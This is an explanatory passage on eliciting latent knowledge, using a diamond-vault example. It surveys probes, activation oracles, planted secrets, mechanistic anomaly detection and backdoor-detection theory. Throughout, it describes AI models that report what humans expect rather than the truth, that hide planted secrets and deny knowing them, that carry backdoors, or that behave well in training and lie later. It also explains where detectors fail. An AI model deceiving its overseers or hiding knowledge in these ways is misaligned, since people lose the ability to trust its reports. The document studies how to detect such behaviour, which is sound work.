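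Lang and Forré's framework can solve this problem by restricting the values that R may take. If the owner cares only about the diamond and not about the picture, the second entry of R is 0, and the three cases then determine the other two entries. This assumption is very plausible, and the owner can state it without having seen a hidden theft. But applying it requires knowing which number in the machine stands for the picture and which for the diamond.

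Nobody can write down λ or ε in practice, so Lang and Forré propose using a large AI model for each. The first model processes the full situation and stands in for λ. The second imitates what the human understands and stands in for ε. Their theory requires that a *linear ontology translation* exists, meaning a single matrix that turns the first model's internal states into the human's feature strengths and the second model's into the human's beliefs. The method doesn't require finding this matrix. It trains a linear readout on the second model's states to predict the ratings, then attaches the same readout to the first model.

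Researchers have found many human concepts stored along straight directions in language models, which is some evidence for a matrix of this kind. Lang and Forré don't claim that the match is exact in current models. An exact match would require the model to encode every relevant fact. Their example of a fact that might matter to someone is whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is true.

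They regard imitating human beliefs as the most speculative part. One could show the model only what the human saw, which works if the human lacks information only because it wasn't in the observation. Otherwise, one could prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. But a prompt may change the model's output without changing its internal state, and an earlier version may have different blind spots from a person's.

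The owner can check part of the coverage condition without labels, by computing whether a plan's internal state is a weighted sum of the imitation's states. Even if the plan passes, an error of 0.1 in a rating can become an error of 10 in the value of the direction that matters when that direction appears in the imitation's states only with strength 0.01. The owner can also use anchors to test whether a linear translation works on anchored states, but not whether the same matrix is right for a hidden theft, or whether the imitation model would be fooled by exactly the plans that fool the owner.

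### Matching two models by their shape

It may be possible to match two models without any paired examples. A table of distances between cities is enough to draw a map of a country, though the map may be rotated or mirrored. Two world models may likewise use different numbers but place the same things near each other.

*Gromov–Wasserstein alignment* turns this into a calculation. Let D_ik be the distance between points i and k in one model, and D′_jl the distance between points j and l in the other. Let T_ij be the share of weight that matches point i with point j. The method looks for the T that minimises

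Σ (D_ik − D′_jl)² T_ij T_kl.

The sum is zero when matched pairs are equally far apart in both models. *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) used the method to match words in different languages without a dictionary.

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between the vectors that two models produce from text, without using any text that both models had processed. The training requires translated vectors to resemble the target model's own, to keep the same distances from each other, and to return to where they started when translated back. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between a translated vector and the target model's own vector for the same text reached 0.92. For some pairs of models, the method also matched more than 8,000 shuffled vectors to their counterparts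 without a mistake.

These results make it more plausible that different models share a common shape. Matching by shape produces a translation, whereas the theorem on natural latents only shows that one exists. The translation may still be wrong, because a shape with symmetries can be matched in more than one way.

Take two features of the vault, whether the diamond is there and whether the video shows one. The four combinations form the corners of a square:

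| State | Diamond there | Video shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 1 | 1 |
| Empty pedestal on video | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden theft | 0 | 1 |
| Broken camera | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the owner has a concept of all four states and places them in the same square. The correct match gives a sum of zero. So does the match that exchanges "the diamond is there" with "the video shows a diamond", because reflecting the square in its diagonal keeps every distance the same. Under this second match, a hidden theft in the machine's model becomes a broken camera in the owner's. The reporter then outputs that the diamond is safe but missing from the video, when the diamond is gone and the video still shows it.

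A square has eight symmetries. Anchors for the ordinary night and the empty pedestal rule out six of them, but not the exchange, because it leaves both corners in place.

Other information can show which match is correct. If broken cameras are ten times as common as hidden thefts, matching the frequencies would distinguish them, but an owner who has never noticed a hidden theft doesn't know how often they happen. An anchor for visible tampering works better. In the three-feature vault, visible tampering is at distance 1 from a hidden theft and √3 from a broken camera, so only the correct match preserves these distances. The same anchors were not enough to determine the linear map.

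Matching distances extends the map to a hidden theft by assuming that the theft is as similar to every other state in the machine's model as it is in the owner's. But a network may represent a well-executed theft almost the same way as an ordinary night, or give some features far more weight than the owner would. Then no match between the two models preserves every distance, and the best match may be wrong. The owner can test the assumption by comparing distances between anchored states in both models, but can't test it for the hidden theft, which has no anchor.

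The owner's recorded judgements also contain no hidden theft to match, so the owner has to imagine one and say what it would resemble.

### An AI system that explains instead of pleasing

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes making honesty part of the system's purpose. The proposed *Scientist AI* would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. One part produces theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions. Both parts attach probabilities to their outputs.

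Such a system can treat an owner's label as one more observation to explain, so training need not reward it for repeating the label. If the owner writes "here" after watching a replayed video, the label fits the theory that someone fooled the owner just as well as the theory that the diamond was there. The system could predict that the owner will write "here" and still answer that the diamond is gone.

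The system also has to work out what the word "diamond" in a question refers to. Suppose it considers two readings of the owner's language, one in which "here" means that the diamond is in the vault, and another in which it means that the vault looks that way to the owner. Both readings explain every correctly labelled anchor, so adding more of these anchors doesn't change their relative probability. If the system halves a reading's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it, and the first, honest reading is three bits longer, the odds against the honest reading are 8 to 1.

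Even so, probabilities can protect the owner. On an ordinary night both readings give "here". During a hidden theft they disagree, and the system would assign "gone" a probability of 1/9 (about 11%). An owner who rejects every plan with more than a 5% chance of theft would keep the diamond, even though the system considers the wrong reading more likely. If the honest reading were 20 bits longer than the wrong one, the probability of "gone" would be about one in a million, and the rule would fail.

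Friedl and colleagues cite the proposal as an attempt at a system that is "honest by design", but say that their descriptions and results apply to it too. They are right that a system isn't exempt from these results merely because it is not an agent in the ordinary sense. Their formalism requires only answers and a score, and a machine that only answers questions has both.

The impossibility result may not cover Scientist AI, because Theorem 5.2 also assumes that training is indifferent between an honest agent and an evaluation simulator. A system that reasoned exactly from stated starting probabilities would not be indifferent, since those probabilities determine how much weight each reading gets. Its developers could try to prove that the honest reading gets enough weight. If they can't, then for all they know training may produce either agent, which meets Friedl and colleagues' definition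 of indifference.

A real Scientist AI would also be a neural network that only approximates this reasoning. Its developers could check whether events it rates 80% likely happen 80% of the time, but only for events whose outcomes they can establish. A network could pass that check and still give "gone" a probability near zero after a hidden theft, either because its starting probabilities lead to that answer or because it has learned to give answers that people would accept.

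## Reading or flagging a hidden state from the machine's internals

An owner who can inspect the machine's activations can use them to read or flag a hidden state. Reading it means finding out what the state is, for example with a small classifier that outputs whether the diamond is gone. Flagging it means detecting that the machine isn't working as it did on the anchors, and refusing to act. The owner can do this without translating the state or knowing what is wrong with the plan, so flagging might help even where nobody can fit a reliable map. Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule out either approach, because it concerns training on the machine's behaviour alone.

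### Truthful for Alice, wrong for Bob

To test a reading method, researchers need a model that represents the truth but outputs something else. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of yes/no questions. They fine-tuned each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" was in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was "Bob". For addition problems, the faulty rule is to accept a result only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 45 = 78 is accepted and 23 + 45 = 68 is rejected. For questions about whether a city is in the Northern hemisphere, the rule is to answer yes if the city lies east of Greenwich.

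They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob's. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. The score works as in the tampering benchmark, but for ranking true statements above false ones, so guessing gets 0.5. Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between Bob and Alice a probe closes:

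share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers scored 0.53, the floor, and one trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87, the ceiling. The best method runs the model twice, once with "true" appended to the question and once with "false", and gives the probe both sets of activations. It scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the probe didn't have to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, it recovered 89%.

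The result bears directly on the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. In Alice's prompts, the model has learned to give the true answer, so the training labels can't determine whether a probe will track the truth or the model's output. Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those in later layers sometimes tracked the output and so gave wrong answers on Bob's prompts.

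Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer that keeps at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing, measured on cases like the training ones. If the best layer scores 0.90, its advantage is 0.40, and the rule selects the first layer that scores at least 0.88. An owner could apply this rule without labels for Bob. But the researchers proposed it partly because they had seen how each layer did on Bob's questions, so the owner would have to trust that another network is organised in the same way.

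They also tried two methods that need labels only to decide which end of the scale means "true". One looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Each method recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on everything, including Bob's questions. Their advantage is that they rarely followed the model's output.

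A probe doesn't have to be more accurate than a human to be useful, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a human and a probe each independently miss 10% of thefts, only 1% get past both. In the SmartVault, the search leaves only thefts that the human would miss, so only the probe can catch them and 10% would get through.

Quirky models may also be easier to read than a vault's predictor. Their fine-tuning rewarded correct answers whenever the name was Alice, which encouraged the model to compute the facts that the probe is meant to detect. The predictor is not trained to answer where the diamond is. The researchers could score the probes only because the correct answer to every test case was available to them, as in the tampering benchmark.

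### Secrets that a model uses but doesn't state

A model may also use a fact that appears in neither its prompt nor its training data. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of secret in language models.

| Model | Secret | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | One word, such as "gold" | Gives hints but never states the word |
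| Side constraint | An encoded instruction in the prompt | Obeys the instruction without revealing it |
| User gender | Whether the user is male or female | Gives advice that fits, but denies knowing |

A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, used various tools to guess the secret. Some tools read the audited model's activations. The *logit lens* applies the network's output stage to a middle layer, which shows the words that layer's activations would make most likely. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations into a few active features, many of which people can label. Other methods used only the model's behaviour. For example, the researchers started the audited model's answer with "My secret is" and let it finish the sentence, or had it write the user's next message.

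The tools that read activations clearly helped the auditor during ordinary conversations, in which the models were using their secrets. They gave almost no help on the models before fine-tuning, so they were detecting the planted secret and not something general. When someone asked for the secret directly, the behavioural methods did better. They uncovered the side constraint and the user's gender more than 90% of the time, while the tools that read activations gave a smaller improvement over guessing from the conversation. Almost no method worked on the Taboo models.

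Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to answer a direct question without representing its secret at that moment. Reading activations shows an owner what the machine is computing now, not everything stored in its weights. The owner would therefore need to read the vault's predictor while it forecasts the plan in question, and if the forecast skips over the theft, the activations won't represent it.

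Their first draft was more optimistic about the Taboo models. They had fine-tuned those models only on material connected with the secret, which biased the activations towards it and made it unrealistically easy to find. In the final version, they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. In an earlier proof of concept, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), members of the same group had found both behavioural and internal methods effective on a Taboo model. Planted secrets are convenient because the researchers know the answer, but planting a secret can leave traces that one acquired in ordinary training would not.

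### Asking a second model about the activations

A probe answers one question. *Activation Oracles* describes readers that accept any question. The oracle is a further-trained copy of the model it reads, and its prompt contains the question and some placeholder positions. At each placeholder, the researchers add an activation vector v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

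Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the added vector has the same length as the existing activation. The oracle then generates a text answer.

The oracles are trained on three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model has received, answering yes/no questions about a text, and predicting the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The training set has about a million examples, and training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one high-end processor. The training data included no activations from fine-tuned models, so planted secrets test whether the oracles generalise.

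On 20 Taboo models, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that read activations. It recovered the side constraint 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These are clear improvements, but the oracle still failed to name the secret word about four times out of five.

In a harder test, the researchers fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracle had to use the activations to state facts about that person, such as their favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The target models may have caused some of the failures. They answered open questions about these people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes/no questions about the same facts, so the activations may not have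 held the facts in a stable form.

The test used only names to guard against a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns about: an oracle can appear to read a model's thoughts when it has merely reconstructed the surrounding text from the activations and answered from that. This is the human simulator's method, applied to text instead of video. One of the three training tasks, predicting the neighbouring words, rewards this method because it trains the oracle to recover what anyone could have observed. The task still improved results on most tests, including those where the text didn't contain the answer. The 2026 paper proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will come from a better version of this self-supervised task.

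Oracles are also poorly calibrated. Their training doesn't teach them to express doubt, so they often answer even when they have little evidence. In the vault, an oracle might answer "the diamond is on its pedestal" either because the predictor's state implies it or because that is the usual answer, and the owner couldn't tell which from the answer alone.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, instead of relying on an outside reader. The rationale is that models explain their own computations better than other models do. But even a persona with direct access to what the model knows about the theft has to learn to report it, and the owner can't reward it for doing so in cases the owner would mislabel.

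### Is the diamond on camera for the usual reason?

Flagging starts from a different question. In 2022 Paul Christiano set out a method called *mechanistic anomaly detection* in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. It has four steps:

1. Collect trusted situations in which the predictor forecasts a diamond on camera and the diamond really is there.
2. Find an explanation of why the predictor's computation produces this forecast.
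3. For a new plan whose forecast also shows a diamond, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. If it doesn't, treat the plan as unsafe.

The forecast needs explaining because the pattern is so specific. Millions of pixels form a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it stays the same from one moment to the next. Christiano wants an explanation in terms of the network's weights and inputs, since saying that training made the predictor match reality wouldn't help with a new plan. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes.

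Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The old explanation for why the picture stays the same no longer applies, because it now depends on the robber having studied the diamond's appearance and built something that reflects light in the same way. Even a replica correct down to the last atom would break the explanation. Atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a very large disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind. Christiano suggests that one could define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

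Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for unusual inputs, the method should raise an alarm only when an input triggers a different computation from the usual one, even if the input looks ordinary. A strange input that goes through the usual computation should not raise an alarm.

The three-feature vault shows why this can succeed where a translation map fails. The relation v = d + c holds on every anchor but not during undetectable tampering. The owner can find this relation in the recorded numbers without knowing which feature stands for the diamond, so the anchors are enough for the owner to tell that a hidden theft is unlike all of them. If a thief leaves a fake and the feature n becomes 1 for the first time, the owner can notice that too.

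This is much harder in real networks. Suppose the internal state has 4,000 entries and the owner has 1,000 anchors. The anchors span at most 1,000 of the 4,000 dimensions, so nearly every new state will break some relation that held on all the anchors, even when nothing unusual has happened. The owner needs to know which broken relations matter, and the explanation in step 2 is supposed to identify them.

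ARC had no adequate definition of an explanation when Christiano wrote. Proof is too strict a standard, since nobody expects to prove that a physical simulation keeps diamonds where they are. ARC was trying to formalise a weaker kind of argument that new considerations can overturn. It thought there was a good chance that no plan, including its own, would find explanations for large networks automatically. It remained hopeful partly because, in the cases where its search methods failed, training also seemed unable to find the direct translator, even with correct labels.

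### Detectors on quirky models

Without a theory of explanation, researchers have tested simpler detectors that measure how far the machine's internal state lies from trusted ones. Mallen and colleagues took the outputs of their probes at every layer as a list of numbers x, computed the average μ and the spread Σ of these lists for Alice's easy questions, and scored each new case by the *Mahalanobis distance*

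√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance counts a deviation as large if the trusted cases rarely vary in that direction. With the best probes, the detector ranked a random hard question for Bob more unusual than a random hard question for Alice 95% of the time, although it had seen no examples of Bob.

A detector could do this by recognising the name. EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen works, therefore repeated the experiment with 16 names for truthful behaviour and 16 for faulty behaviour, and tested the detector only on names that weren't in its trusted cases. That made detection harder on several data sets.

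*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports results for two base models. The scores below are for the best detector in each setting, averaged over data sets.

| What the detector could learn from | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted cases only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Trusted cases and unlabelled test cases | 0.94 | 0.79 |

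The lower row applies to an owner who can collect suspicious plans for a while and improve the detector gradually. Detection is also easier there because Bob always errs in the same way, so the unlabelled cases contain many examples of one kind of anomaly. The upper row applies to an owner who has to catch a new kind of theft the first time.

The averages combine very different results across tasks. On Llama, detectors averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on the arithmetic tasks, but 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on whether a review is positive, which is no better than guessing. Llama had learned to treat Alice and Bob differently on the population and review tasks, unlike some other tasks where it had not and there was no difference to detect.

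The best predictor of a detector's success was the distance between the average internal state for Alice and the average for Bob, which Johnston and colleagues square and divide by the total variance of the states. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's Alice and Bob states were closer together than Mistral's, even though Llama is the more capable model. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but it would be a bad sign for this approach if such states were generally closer together in more capable models.

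More elaborate detectors didn't solve the problem. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that sparse autoencoders and another learned way of redescribing activations performed about as well as the plain distance between activations. The method closest to Christiano's idea was *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. It sometimes worked where activations failed. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, one such detector scored 0.93 with Mistral, compared with 0.57 for the plain distance. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new methods consistently beat simple ones that use only activations, and that combining the two kinds brought no significant gain.

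EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority. The Llama models had learned to be wrong in a systematic way that the detectors couldn't reliably find. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be good enough where little is at stake.

These failures are stronger evidence against using distance as a substitute for explanation than against the original proposal. None of the detectors includes an explanation of why the model gives its answer, so they can miss a change of mechanism that moves the activations only slightly. Nobody has yet run the four steps on a large network with the kind of explanation ARC wants, so the proposal remains untested at that scale.

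### Can two mechanisms always be told apart?

Even with a perfect definition of an explanation, two mechanisms inside a network might be too entangled for anyone to separate in a reasonable time. ARC's hope depends on always being able to separate them efficiently.

A fast test can sometimes distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same output. Every prime number n divides 2ⁿ − 2, but so do a few numbers that aren't prime, such as 341 = 11 × 31. A program that checks only this property accepts both 341 and the prime 337, but for different reasons. Mathematicians have fast tests that separate the two cases, but no general law guarantees that such a test exists for every pair of mechanisms.

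Christiano suggests several ways to gather evidence. One uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors 50 cells apart along each axis, where the second fires 200 steps after the first. In every trusted case, a single *glider*, a small pattern that moves diagonally, travels from one sensor to the other and triggers both. In the test cases, two separate gliders trigger the sensors with the same timing by coincidence. Another test could look for a difference in language models between a story character who answers wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer and one who does so because the character would lie.

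His cleanest test uses a *backdoor*, behaviour planted in a model that appears only on special inputs called triggers. The defender receives the model and an input and has to decide whether the input is a trigger. ARC expects this to be far easier than inspecting a model for backdoors without seeing a trigger. To make the task hard, the test requires the defender to commit to a detection method before the attacker plants the backdoor.

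*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines this contest mathematically. The attacker starts with a function and a randomly chosen trigger. They must change the function's output on the trigger while leaving it unchanged on all but a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, and the altered function must belong to an agreed class. The defender then sees the altered function and one input, which is either the trigger or an ordinary input.

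If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends essentially on how flexible the class is. A standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender can win when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by this number. With a VC dimension of 1,000, the defender can win against an alteration that affects one input in a million, but may not be able to win against one that affects 1% of inputs.

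The theorem also covers defenders with limited time, provided that functions of this class can be learned efficiently from examples. The defender draws, say, 10,000 ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains a fresh function on the results. If ε is one in a million, there is a 99% chance that none of the labels comes from an altered input. The fresh function then usually gives the original answer on the trigger, so its disagreement with the suspect function exposes the backdoor. For sufficiently rich classes, however, cryptographic results imply that some planted behaviour escapes every efficient test.

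The bad news concerns behaviour that a skilled attacker has deliberately scrambled, and ordinary training may never produce anything like it, so an owner can take some comfort. But the good news doesn't transfer easily either, because the theorem assumes that the trigger is a random draw from ordinary inputs, whereas the vault's search selects its plans. If hidden thefts are unlike any plan the owner would normally sample, the fresh function may be wrong about them, and its disagreements will mean little.

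### What refusal costs

Mallen and colleagues point out that the right cut-off for a detector depends on how bad false alarms are compared with misses, and that choosing one is awkward when the detector has learned from easy cases but must accept hard ones.

Suppose the values a detector assigns to safe plans and to hidden thefts follow bell curves of the same width. To catch 95% of the thefts, a detector with a score of 0.95 must also reject about 25% of the safe plans. A detector with a score of 0.79, the best average on Llama, must reject about 69%. The search described earlier left 1,000 safe plans and ten hidden thefts, so the owner would lose about 250 safe plans with the first detector and about 690 with the second. With either detector, an average of 0.5 thefts would get through. An owner who needs only one good plan might gladly accept either loss of safe plans.

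But the owner can't calculate this threshold without correctly labelled hidden thefts. Trusted cases show only how often the detector rejects safe plans of familiar kinds.

The owner also does not learn how the detector will treat safe plans of unfamiliar kinds. Christiano considers this the more severe difficulty. Suppose nobody attempted a robbery in any of the trusted cases, so the diamond was always on camera because no one had touched it. Now a burglar arrives, and the system finds a new way to stop him. The diamond is on camera for a different reason than before, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag a fake picture. It would then block the kind of plan that the owner built the vault to find.

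How much this matters depends on how finely the explanation divides mechanisms. If the relevant mechanism is only the path from the diamond to the camera, a plan can pass even if it uses a trap that no human understands, because light still reflects off an untouched diamond.

Christiano also sketches a remedy that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Whether nobody tries to steal the diamond or a clever defence stops the thief, its safety is the common cause of both sensors' normal readings. When a robber tampers with both sensors, the common cause is the robber's plan. A detector could therefore accept new reasons for the diamond's safety while still requiring that its safety explain why the sensors agree. ARC set this idea aside until it had a clearer notion of explanation.

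The opposite failure occurs when the hidden mechanism was already at work in the trusted cases. Christiano allows for a small number of such cases by assuming that the bad reasons together account for at most a fraction ε of the cases where the diamond appears. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases might then be the complete set of good ones. A new plan passes only if every such set can explain why the diamond appears under that plan.

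On five of the owner's 10,000 recorded nights (0.05%), the camera replayed old footage. Suppose that on three other nights (0.03%), a guard fought off a burglar. With ε at 0.1%, the set that leaves out both replays and guards still explains 99.92% of the nights, so the detector rejects any plan that relies on either. With ε at 0.04%, no set may leave out the replays, but one may still leave out the guard, so the detector accepts a plan that relies on a replay and rejects one that relies on the guard. No value of ε makes the detector reject the replay and accept the guard, because the guard is the rarer of the two.

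The method has nothing to flag if the same mechanism produces the forecast in every case. A predictor that has learned only that videos from this vault end with a diamond will forecast a diamond for the same reason whether or not a thief has been there. Because the method only detects departures from normal operation, it can't show that normal operation never depended on whether the diamond was there.

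Christiano hopes the method would also catch a model that behaves well in training only because it expects this to serve some other goal, then gives false answers later. In training, the model's answers vary with its beliefs about the world. The same parts of the network would produce the later answers, but he hopes those would vary with the model's strategy instead.

Rejecting every plan may also lose the diamond if a burglar is already at the door, and Christiano accepts that even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some settings. Suppose a lost diamond costs $1 million and turning down a plan costs $500. Refusal is then worthwhile if the chance that a flagged plan is a theft exceeds 0.05%. An owner may be confident that the chance is above this low threshold without knowing it exactly. But if a system has to act every minute and each refusal is expensive, ignoring the alarm could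 easily be the better choice by the same calculation.

When the owner can tolerate refusing a flagged plan, the alarm gives people time to investigate. If they work out what the plan would have done, they can label it and train on it, which gives them a reference point they didn't have before. If they can't, the owner can only keep refusing plans of that kind, and after enough refusals will be tempted to raise the alarm's threshold.
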